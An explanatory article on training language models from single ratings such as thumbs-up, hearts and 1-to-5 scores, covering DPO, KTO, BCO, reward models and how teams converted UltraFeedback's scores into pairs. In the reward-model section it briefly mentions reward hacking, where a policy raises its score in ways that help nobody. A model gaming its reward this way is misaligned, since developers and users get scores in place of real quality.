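# Training language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and annotators

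## What ratings and comparisons are, and how models learn from them

A rating is a judgement of a single answer on its own, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a score from 1 to 5. Chat applications that run on language models usually show thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons under each answer. Suppose a user asks for a pancake recipe without eggs, gets one that calls for two eggs, and clicks the thumbs-down. The company's log now holds the prompt, the recipe and a mark showing that this user disliked the recipe. The log contains no comparison, because nobody saw a second answer to that prompt.

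Developers would like to train the next version of the model on records like this one, but the best-known training methods start from records in which a person has seen two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. A few concepts help explain why those methods use a second answer and what developers can do without one.

### Probabilities, the policy and the reference model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Real answers often have hundreds of tokens, and their probabilities are so small that programs add the logarithms of the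 token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities.

Pretraining adjusts a model to make a very large body of text as probable as possible. The resulting model is good at continuing text and not much else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, and finally plant breeders' rights.

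Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue the same kind of training on them, which makes those answers more probable and teaches the model to reply to a question instead of continuing its text. This stage can use part of a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the answers that users liked can serve as examples. It can't use the thumbs-down on the pancake recipe, because nothing in its loss (the quantity that training reduces) pushes a particular answer's probability lower.

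Methods that do learn from bad answers usually work with two copies of the fine-tuned model. One copy, the policy, changes during training. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is a probability distribution over answers, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, for an answer $y$, a prompt $x$ and adjustable parameters $\theta$. The other copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen, and training penalizes the policy for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that without this penalty, the policy can drift to texts where the quality estimates no longer hold, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

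The two copies together yield a number for any answer, the implicit reward:

$$\hat r = \beta \log \frac{p}{q}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the policy gives the answer, $q$ is the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, which some papers leave out of the definition. Suppose the reference model gives an answer probability 0.001. When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the ratio $p/q$ is 1 and the implicit reward is 0. If training doubles the policy's probability to 0.002, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69, and if training halves it to 0.0005, the logarithm is about −0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are about 0.069 and −0.069. The implicit reward measures how far training has moved the policy towards an answer or away from it, and is calculated from the two models' probabilities rather than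 supplied by a person.

### Why a comparison needs two answers to one prompt

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers to it, with the better answer marked as the winner, $y_w$, and the other as the loser, $y_l$. Researchers call this paired data. Unpaired data consist of single answers, each with its own label, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a company's log.

Learning from people's choices requires an assumption about how they choose, usually the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. In this model, each answer has a hidden reward, and the chance that a person picks answer 1 over answer 2 depends only on the difference $r_1 - r_2$, passed through the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each answer has a 50% chance of being picked when the rewards are equal, and an answer whose reward is one unit higher has about a 73% chance.

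Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts the implicit reward in the place of the hidden one and then adjusts the policy until the choices that people really made become as probable as possible. For a pair whose winner and loser have the implicit rewards $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \hat r_w - \hat r_l \right)$$

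Training lowers the average of this quantity over all the pairs in the dataset. In the example above, if the answer whose probability doubled is the winner and the one whose probability halved is the loser, the difference in implicit reward is 0.139. The logistic function of that difference is 0.535, and the loss on this pair is 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start of training. Each further step makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The size of the step depends on a weight, $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, which is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favors the loser and close to 0 when it strongly favors the winner.

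That both answers belong to the same prompt is what makes the algebra work. Suppose the goal is a policy with high reward that does not drift far from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known form of the best such policy and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \hat r_*(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\hat r_*$ is the implicit reward computed with that best policy. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it impractical to compute. Because it depends only on the prompt, it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the rewards of answers to two different prompts leaves an unknown remainder, $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$. With a single answer, there is no second reward to subtract, so $Z(x)$ remains.

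Because of this cancellation, we cannot tell from a comparison whether both answers were good or both were useless. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither people's choices nor the best policy. Lambert makes the same point about the data, where the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative. The thumbs-down on the pancake recipe, by contrast, is an absolute judgment, and the open question is how a loss can use it.

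### Where ratings come from

The most familiar ratings come from users, as thumbs or emoji. In Meta's chatbot, for example, users can press and hold a message to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on these hearts. Because a heart has no negative counterpart, the researchers counted every answer without one as a negative example, which groups answers people disliked with answers nobody bothered to mark.

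Paid annotators give scores, usually under written guidelines. On Lambert's sample scale, 5 means an answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means it is acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. Some projects collect a separate score for each quality, such as helpfulness or safety. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) calls all such scores cardinal feedback, in contrast to ordinal feedback, which gives only an order. It also warns that annotators use scales inconsistently and tend to choose scores near the middle. Anyone who inherits a dataset should check whether values from 1 to 5 are ratings of single answers, because annotators who compare two answers often use a five-point scale too, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

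Another language model can score the answers. Developers give it the prompt and the answer, perhaps with a rubric, and get back a number. This costs far less than human rating, but the scores reflect the judging model's biases. When an answer's result can be checked, as with code, a test suite can supply a yes-or-no rating, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Other signals come from behaviour, such as whether a programmer accepts or deletes a suggested line of code, or whether a user asks the same question again, stays in the conversation or comes back the next day. *WildReward* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model reads the user's next message and sorts it into approval, complaint or neither, and "neither" is by far the largest group. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the example of a system that advises on patients' blood sugar and sends alerts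 to caregivers. Acting on an alert counts as positive feedback, and dismissing it counts as negative. The person never says what any of these actions means, so the meaning has to be inferred. A caregiver, for example, may dismiss a good alert because somebody has already dealt with the problem.

### Three routes from ratings to a trained model

A developer can turn a log of ratings into pairs if it contains prompts with at least two rated answers. The higher-rated answer becomes the winner, and the developer trains the model on the pairs with DPO or another paired loss. Annotators who score several answers to each prompt produce suitable data directly. Users' thumbs mostly do not, since each user writes a prompt in their own words and receives one reply, so the developer has to find or generate a second answer.

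The developer can also label each answer desirable or undesirable instead of pairing answers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is already such a label, while a score needs a threshold, the value at or above which an answer counts as desirable. An unpaired loss then trains the model on each answer separately. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which treats the implicit reward as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. This reference point is a level of implicit reward and is unrelated to the threshold on the scores. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), as *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes it, treats the implicit reward as the output of a yes/no classifier. A DPO record has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, while a KTO record has a prompt, one answer and a true-or-false label.

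The remaining route goes through a reward model, a separate model that developers train to predict the rating from the prompt and the answer. Han and colleagues' version estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. Reinforcement learning follows: the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The quantity to maximise is

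$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \right)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and so measures how far it has drifted from the reference model.

The advantage of this route over training on the logged answers alone is that the policy gets a score for answers that no person rated. But it takes more computing resources. By Roitman's count, DPO and KTO use two models, while proximal policy optimization, the classic reinforcement learning method, uses four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a component that estimates expected reward. The reward model only estimates what people want, so the policy can raise its score in ways that help nobody, which researchers call reward hacking.

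Online DPO, which Roitman also describes, combines these routes. The policy generates several new answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. A developer could train that reward model on thumbs ratings, which would bring ratings of single answers into a paired loss.

### Scarce pairs and plentiful ratings

The choice between ratings and comparisons matters first because comparisons are expensive. Ethayarajh and colleagues call preferences relatively scarce and expensive to collect, and *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) calls the cost often prohibitive. (The "unpaired data" in that paper are answers with no human label, not ratings.) Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data vendor comes to about $500,000 for some six weeks of deliveries, and he expects more waste in the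 early batches than in the later ones. Comparisons also go out of date. Different models have different habits of phrasing, and Lambert stresses that the answers in the data should come from the model in training or a close relative. Ratings from a live product concern the deployed model's own answers and keep arriving for as long as people use it.

Some deployed products collect comparisons from their users. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two answers to choose from, and image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, so every selection is a comparison. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports the view that paid labelers can plausibly give comparisons and real users of deployed systems cannot, which is too strong as a general rule. With text, though, the user has to read twice as much, and the two answers on Lambert's screen were so alike that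 he uses them to show how noisy such choices can be.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that a thumbs-up can mean different things to different evaluators. One person gives it to any answer that works, while another saves it for the rare answer that delights them. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers at the same time, and this ranks close contenders far better than ratings do.

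Ratings are also sparse, and users choose whether and when to give them. In Han and colleagues' data, only about one in a thousand messages received a heart. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers the development of chatbot characters in a live product, describes users who leave a clarifying question unrated and then rate the final answer positively. A developer who counted missing ratings as disapproval would train the model on such data to stop asking clarifying questions.

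Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the premise that a large number of ratings could make up for the weaker signal in each one. More ratings do reduce the effect of random errors, such as accidental clicks, but they don't correct for a habit that most raters share, such as clicking only when the conversation is over.

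## Turning ratings into pairs or into yes/no labels

Suppose two annotators score a chatbot's eight answers to five prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The two answers to prompt A scored 5 and 4, the two to prompt B both scored 3, and the two to prompt C scored 2 and 1. Prompts D and E have one answer each, which scored 5 and 2 respectively. One annotator scored the answers to A and D, and the other scored the rest.

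Developers can convert this small log into preference pairs or into desirable and undesirable labels. Either conversion can follow several rules, which give different results for some of the answers.

### Pairing answers to the same prompt

If the answer with the higher score wins, prompt A gives a pair in which the 5 beats the 4, and prompt C gives one in which the 2 beats the 1. Prompt B gives no pair because its scores are tied and developers usually discard ties. D and E give none either. Pairing D's 5 with E's 2 would not help, since the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't cancel across prompts. The developers get two pairs and leave half of their answers unused.

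The remaining pairs preserve the order of the ratings but not the scores themselves, so the good answer that scored 4 is now rejected and the poor answer that scored 2 is chosen. DPO training on these pairs makes the 4 less likely and the 2 more likely, although annotators scored the 4 higher. If a log contains many prompts like C, training repeatedly pushes the model towards answers that people scored 2.

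Turning ratings into pairs loses less information when a prompt has more answers. Four answers with different scores give six pairs, and if the scores are 5, 4, 2 and 1, the answer scored 4 wins two of its pairs and loses one. But the same few answers then recur during training. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, trained a reward model partly on Reddit comments and on summaries, and took at most five pairs per prompt from those datasets to keep the model from overfitting to particular prompts.

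Developers can also put the size of the score gap back into the loss. Ordinary DPO treats every pair as if the winner would win every time. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, use a softer target $t$, which depends on the gap $m$ between the two scores and on a constant $\gamma$ that they tune:

$$\mathcal{L} = -t \log \sigma(d) - (1-t) \log \sigma(-d), \qquad t = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

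Here $d$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. When $t$ is 1, this is the DPO loss, which keeps falling as $d$ grows. When $t$ is below 1, the loss is lowest at $d = \gamma m$, and training reduces $d$ if it goes past that point. For a 7-billion-parameter model and scores from 1 to 10, Kim and colleagues chose a $\gamma$ of 1.1, which turns a gap of one point into a target of 0.75 and a gap of three points into 0.96. A tie gets a target of 0.5, so even prompt B could be used in training, as a pair whose implicit rewards should be equal. But the pairs from A and C both have a gap of one point and get the same target, so the loss still doesn't distinguish two good answers from two bad ones.

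Pairs built from scores also combine two separate judgements, each with its own error. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wanted to compare reward models trained on ratings with those trained on comparisons. They decided that "retrofitting" ratings into preferences was not sufficient for this, so they collected both kinds of judgement for the same answers.

### Finding a second answer for a lone rating

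Developers can still use the answers to D and E in pairs if they find another answer to the same prompt. The easiest way is to have the model write one, which takes seconds. Nobody has rated the new answer, so the developers have to assume which of the two is better, and how safe that assumption is depends on the existing rating.

Suppose new answers would score like the eight in the log. A new answer to D would score below the 5 six times out of eight and tie with it twice, so calling the 5 the winner is fairly safe. A new answer to E would beat the 2 five times, tie with it twice and lose once. But a new answer would beat a lone 3 three times and lose to it three times, so the label on that pair would be no better than chance.

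Whether a new answer can safely be assumed better or worse than a rated one depends on how many answers people like. If users would like 80% of a product's answers, a new answer is usually better than one with a thumbs-down. But it is also as good as one with a thumbs-up 80% of the time, so most pairs made from thumbs-up answers record a difference that doesn't exist. Good products should therefore benefit more from regenerating answers to prompts whose answers got a thumbs-down than from doing the same for thumbs-up answers.

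Some methods rely on this kind of assumption for the whole dataset. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes sampling 32 or 64 answers per prompt from the fine-tuned model and filtering them to find the losing answers. The self-play methods that *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* covers treat the human's answer as the winner and the model's as the loser, an assumption that becomes harder to defend as models improve.

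Regeneration can also mislead training. If every winner comes from an old model and every loser from a new one, training can reward the old model's habits of phrasing instead of its better answers. To guard against this, Cui and colleagues collected answers for their dataset from 17 models, including large and small members of the same family, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers.

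Developers can have a person or another model rewrite the old answer instead of asking for a new one. For the pancake recipe with two eggs, the rewrite would replace the eggs and leave the rest alone. The two answers then differ only where the fault was, which makes the pair unusually informative. Developers assume the rewrite is better, which is usually true when the rewriter has a specific fault to fix, but a careless rewrite can introduce a new one. For a 5 like D's, the rewrite would have to make the answer worse on purpose.

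A log may also contain an answer given to another user for the same prompt. Exact matches are rare and occur mostly among opening messages, because the prompt in a chat includes the whole conversation up to that point. If the developers accept near-matches, the unknown term for the prompt no longer cancels. If both answers have ratings, the ratings probably come from different people, and an answer that a generous user rated 4 may be worse than one that a strict user rated 3.

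Developers can replace some of this guesswork with a judging model. Argilla, a company that makes tools for labelling training data, published a recipe in which GPT-4 scores both answers in each pair of an existing dataset and gives its reasons. This guards against pairs in which the worse answer is marked as the better one. The judge should score both answers, since ratings from a language model and ratings from a person are on different scales.

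### Labelling each answer on its own

With a threshold of 4, answers that scored 4 or 5 are desirable and the rest are undesirable. This rule uses all eight answers, labeling three desirable and five undesirable. The lone answers to D and E count as much as the others. The order within A is lost because the 5 and the 4 get the same label, and the order within C is lost too. The table compares this rule with some alternatives. A plus sign means desirable (or chosen), a minus sign means undesirable (or rejected), and a dot means the rule leaves the answer out.

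| Rule | A: 5 | A: 4 | B: 3 | B: 3 | C: 2 | C: 1 | D: 5 | E: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs within a prompt | + | − | · | · | + | − | · | · |
| Threshold of 4 | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| Threshold of 5 | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| Threshold of 4, without the 3s | + | + | · | · | − | − | + | − |
| Each prompt's own mean | + | − | · | · | + | − | · | · |
| Each annotator's own mean | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |

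A threshold of 5 leaves two desirable answers and six undesirable ones. It restores the order within A, but it puts a good answer rated 4 in the same class as one rated 1. The rule makes sense if annotators give 4s freely and save 5s for answers they really admire, but makes little sense on a scale like Lambert's, where a 3 already means acceptable.

Dropping the 3s avoids having to label answers that the annotators placed in the middle. Six answers remain, three with each label, and the labels are probably cleaner. But prompt B drops out of the training data, and in a large log the prompts that drop out may have something in common, such as being vague. The model then gets no training on how to handle such prompts.

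A single threshold for the whole log also treats hard and easy prompts alike. If every answer to a hard prompt scores 1 or 2, all of them become undesirable, and training pushes the model away from each without showing it a better one. Comparing each answer with the mean score for its own prompt avoids this. A's mean is 4.5, so the 5 is desirable and the 4 is not. C's mean is 1.5, so the 2 is desirable. These labels are the same as those from the pairs and have the same faults. B's answers equal their mean, as do the lone answers to D and E, so the rule can't label them. Labeling answers "at or above" the mean as desirable would wrongly include E's 2. The rule is more useful when each prompt has many answers, since it can then label all of them instead of only a winner and a loser.

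The last row of the table corrects for the annotators' habits by labeling an answer desirable when it scores above its own annotator's mean. The annotator who scored A and D gave 5, 4 and 5, with a mean of 4.67. The other gave 3, 3, 2, 1 and 2, with a mean of 2.2. The 4 therefore becomes undesirable and both 3s become desirable. These changes are right if the first annotator is generous and the second strict, but wrong if the first received better answers. We can't tell which from the scores alone, so the company would have to give both annotators some of the same answers to find out.

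Means from three or five scores are also very unreliable. The usual remedy is to move each annotator's mean towards the overall mean, here 3.125, and to move it further when the annotator has given fewer scores. If the overall mean counts as three extra scores, the two annotators' means become 3.90 and 2.55. The 4 is then desirable again, the 3s stay desirable, and the log has five desirable answers and three undesirable ones. Adjusting for individual users in this way does almost nothing when they have clicked a thumb only once or twice, so the developers are back to using a common threshold.

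### Giving extreme scores more weight

All of these labels treat a score of 1 and a score just below the threshold as equally undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues briefly address this in the KTO paper. They suggest that the simplest way to use scores with KTO is to label answers by a threshold and give more weight to those with scores far from the middle. Their own experiments start from preference data, so they did not test this advice. They think a loss for scores could be derived from first principles, and that it would matter most when feedback covers several goals at once, but they left this to future work.

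In the example, we can put the boundary at 3.5, halfway between the highest undesirable score and the lowest desirable one, and weight each answer by its distance from the boundary. A 5 gets a weight of 1.5 and a 4 gets 0.5. Among the undesirable answers, a 3 gets 0.5, a 2 gets 1.5 and a 1 gets 2.5. Training now pushes A's 5 up harder than its 4, and C's 1 down harder than its 2, which restores part of the order that the threshold removed. The 3s stay in the data but have little influence, which is a milder version of dropping them.

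Kim and colleagues suggest a different formula for KTO in an appendix, without an experiment. It weights each answer by the logistic function of its score minus the median score. The median here is 3, so a 5 gets a weight of 0.88, a 4 gets 0.73 and a 1 gets 0.12. For undesirable answers, the same formula would give the worst answer in the log the least influence. The developer has to reverse the sign of the difference for those answers, which gives the 1 a weight of 0.88.

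The threshold and the weights both change the balance between the two labels, whatever formula sets the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best when the total weight on desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. With a threshold of 4 and no other weights, each desirable answer in the example should count between 1.67 and 2.5 times as much as an undesirable one. A threshold of 5 raises the range to between 3 and 4.5. With the distance weights, the totals are 3.5 for desirable answers and 6.5 for undesirable ones, so the desirable side needs a further factor between 1.86 and 2.79 if the same guideline holds. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest shifting the balance towards the undesirable side instead.

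### How UltraFeedback's scores became pairs

UltraFeedback, a dataset built by Cui and colleagues, shows how these choices affect real data, because several teams have converted its scores in different ways. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models picked at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 read the four answers to each prompt side by side and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, it read one answer at a time, wrote a critique and gave the answer an overall score from 1 to 10. Only the overall score is a rating in the strict sense, because GPT-4 could compare the answers when it gave the other four scores.

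Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of score, with other datasets mixed in. The two models did about equally well on three of the four tests against human preferences. On the fourth, which uses comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, the model trained on averaged aspect scores agreed with people 65.2% of the time, and the model trained on overall scores 62.0%. They suggest that separate aspects give a more precise assessment, or that seeing all four answers at once kept GPT-4's standards consistent. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both things together.

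For the reward model, they used nearly every pair they could make. Four answers allow six pairs, or about 384,000 for the whole dataset, and they ended up with 340,025. Most of the missing pairs were presumably ties. The loss also includes the score gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( r_w - r_l - m \right)$$

The reward model has to put the winner ahead by more when the gap between the scores is larger.

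Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, instead took one pair per prompt to train their chat model with DPO. The highest-scoring answer became the winner, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the loser. They didn't always use the lowest-scoring answer as the loser because they wanted more variety and a harder task for DPO. This is sensible, because the DPO weight on a pair with an obviously bad loser soon falls towards 0. However, half of the answers go unused. Researchers have kept using the resulting dataset, which has 61,100 training pairs according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

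The Zephyr paper describes the winner as the answer with the highest mean score. According to Argilla, the pairs came from the overall score in the critiques, and some of those scores were wrong. Argilla's *notus-7b-v1*, which documents a model the company released in December 2023, explains that staff sorted the winners by score and found bad answers at the top. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were very negative, but the score beside them was usually 10. Staff found hundreds of such cases by inspection and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

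Picking the highest score is close to the worst rule for data with this fault, because an answer with a false 10 almost always wins, whatever the other answers are like. If each of the 2,000 errors belongs to a different prompt, about 3% of the pairs have a bad answer as the winner. A threshold would give false desirable labels to less than 1% of the answers. Random errors in a score have a similar but smaller effect, since the highest of four scores is due partly to quality and partly to luck.

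Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four aspect scores and still chose the loser at random. The winner changed for about half of the prompts. The false 10s can explain at most a small part of that, so most of the change must come from switching between two scores from the same judge for the same four answers, and from how each version breaks ties.

The trained models differed much less. Argilla used the same starting model and recipe as the Zephyr team and changed only the pairs. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, Argilla's model won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%, and the Zephyr paper puts the uncertainty of its own figure at about one point. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10, Argilla's model scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. With only one training run each, these results are not evidence that the rebuilt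 pairs train a better model, but they do suggest that these benchmarks can't detect even large changes in the pairs. Argilla left open whether repaired critique scores would work better than the aspect scores.

*Preference Datasets for DPO* lists other versions that Argilla has since published. One removes prompts that also appear in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because the overlap had contaminated results on that test. Another pairs each winning response with every losing response instead of one chosen at random.

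Averaging scores over aspects also involves a value judgement. An answer with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 has a mean of 4 and would pass a threshold of 4, even if the 1 is for truthfulness. A developer who cares about one aspect can require a minimum score for it. *Helpful or Safe?* compares the winners in 500 UltraFeedback pairs with the choices of other scoring models. Two general-purpose reward models matched the dataset's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data matched it only 45.2% of the time. With 500 pairs, 45.2% is not far below the 50% expected by chance, and many ordinary prompts probably have little to do with safety. But the pairs clearly don't carry much information about safety.

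Many of the pairs are also close calls. In the cleaned version of the dataset that Kim and colleagues used, 6% of the pairs are ties, with a winner assigned only because the rule required one, and 42% have a gap of one point or less on the ten-point scale. When Kim and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on all the pairs, it scored 7.40 on MT-Bench. Without the ties it scored 6.93, and without any gap of two points or less, which left only 35% of the data, it scored 7.07. With their soft-target loss, it scored 7.53. It's hard to see why removing ties, which carry no information about order, should lower the score by half a point. The drop may come from differences between training runs, and if those differences are that large, the 0.13-point advantage of soft targets over DPO is too small to trust. Kim and colleagues also report whichever saved version of each model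 did best on MT-Bench, which inflates every score.

The case for caution about small gaps is stronger with human votes. Kim and colleagues also used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which a Reddit comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. The gaps between paired comments range from one vote to 43,000. In one pair the scores are 142 and 140, which is no real difference, yet the model trained with DPO gave the winner a 96% chance of being the better answer. The model trained with soft targets gave it 69%. Training with DPO on this data lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.84 to 6.49. Dropping the pairs with a gap of five votes or less raised the score to 7.08, and soft targets raised it to 7.23. Cui and colleagues used a ratio, keeping only pairs in which one comment had more than twice the score of the other. With this rule, a gap of two votes can count when the scores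 are 3 and 1, but not when they are 142 and 140.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained KTO on UltraFeedback, but did not follow their own advice about scores. They started from preference pairs and labelled each winner desirable and each loser undesirable, an assumption they call naive. Hugging Face's KTO trainer makes the same split automatically when given a paired dataset, according to the *TRL documentation*. With UltraFeedback, GPT-4's scores first became a ranking, and the ranking then became absolute labels. Under this rule, the best of four poor answers is labelled desirable, like the 2 in prompt C. If the pairs resemble the cleaned version, a large share of the undesirable labels belong to answers that GPT-4 scored within a point of the winner.

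## How a training loss uses a single rated answer

The training loss uses an answer's label to determine whether training makes the answer more or less likely, and how strongly. KTO and BCO, the best-known losses for single labelled answers, change the answer's probability in the same direction but with different strength. This difference matters most when the label is wrong.

### The KTO loss

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, Ethayarajh and colleagues define the loss as

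$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the implicit reward $\log(p/q)$ and $z_0$ is the reference point. The factor $\beta$ is inside the logistic function, not in $r$. The value $v$ is high when the implicit reward is far above the reference point for a desirable answer, or far below it for an undesirable one. The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, depending on the label. It appears at the front of the loss only to keep the total from going negative.

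Suppose a user gave a thumbs-up to a 240-token answer, and training has since made each token about 5% more likely. The implicit reward is then about 240 × 0.05 = 12. With a reference point of 2, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and weights of 1, the scaled distance $\beta(r - z_0)$ is 1, the value is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and the loss is 0.27. If the user had given a thumbs-down instead, the value would be 0.27 and the loss 0.73.

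The S-shaped curve comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People in their experiments saw outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional dollar mattered less the farther they were from that point. The typical person also weighed a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky's formula raises the distance from the reference point to the power 0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues found this numerically unstable in training and used the logistic function instead, which also flattens as gains or losses grow.

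KTO's default settings have no loss aversion, because both weights are 1 and the curve treats gains and losses of the same size alike. The weights also depend on the answer's label, not on whether its implicit reward is above or below the reference point $z_0$, so a desirable answer whose implicit reward has dropped below $z_0$ still gets $\lambda_D$. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text. The shape of the loss comes from prospect theory, but experiments have to justify its use.

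The constant $\beta$ determines how soon the curve flattens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the scaled distance reaches 3 when the implicit reward is 30 away from the reference point, while with $\beta$ at 0.5 a distance of 6 is enough. Answer length also matters because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. For the implicit reward to reach 30, each token must become about 10% more likely in a 300-token answer, but 2.7 times as likely in a 30-token answer. Long answers therefore reach the flat part of the curve after much smaller per-token changes to the policy.

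Researchers still build on this loss. For example, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it nearly unchanged as the part of its objective that evaluates whole answers.

### Estimating the reference point

In theory, KTO's reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implicit reward of the policy's answers to the prompt. A desirable answer then counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability more than that of the policy's typical answer. Calculating this average would be slow because the policy would have to generate new answers throughout training.

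KTO uses the answers already in the batch instead. The program shifts them by one place, so that the first prompt gets the second answer, the second prompt gets the third, and the last prompt gets the first. It then averages the implicit rewards of these mismatched combinations and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

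Suppose a batch holds the request for eggless pancakes and three unrelated prompts, and the four mismatched pairs of prompt and answer have implicit rewards of 4, −1, 3 and 2. Their mean, 2, is the reference point for the whole batch. If the rewards were −6, 2, −4 and −1, the mean would be −2.25, but the reference point would be 0 because it cannot be negative.

Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid pairing prompts with their own answers because people often picked those answers as clear examples of good or bad ones, which makes their implicit rewards unusually high or low. Clamping the estimate at zero fits the theory, since a KL divergence can't be negative, and makes the estimate less erratic, but it also pushes the estimate upwards. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased but argue that people's own reference points are biased too, towards answers they have recently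 rated. This is a weak defence, because a user rating a pancake recipe doesn't compare it with an answer to somebody else's question about tax.

A better defence is that errors in the reference point do limited harm. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the reference point can change the size of an answer's gradient but not its direction. When the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable answers, the estimate soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say developers can then skip estimating it.

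### Why KTO nearly ignores extreme answers

Write $s$ for the scaled distance $\beta(r - z_0)$. The gradient of the loss for one answer is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \mp\, \lambda_y\, \beta\, \sigma(s)\big(1 - \sigma(s)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

with a minus sign for a desirable answer and a plus sign for an undesirable one. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes desirable answers likelier and undesirable ones less likely. The part that changes from answer to answer as training goes on is the factor $\sigma(s)(1 - \sigma(s))$. It is largest at the reference point, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.045 at a scaled distance of 3 in either direction, and to 0.0025 at a distance of 6.

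The policy has little left to learn from a desirable answer far above the reference point, and any sensible loss would give that answer a small gradient. KTO also gives a small gradient to a desirable answer far below the reference point, which the policy has moved away from despite its label. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this can be an advantage, because such an answer may be mislabeled.

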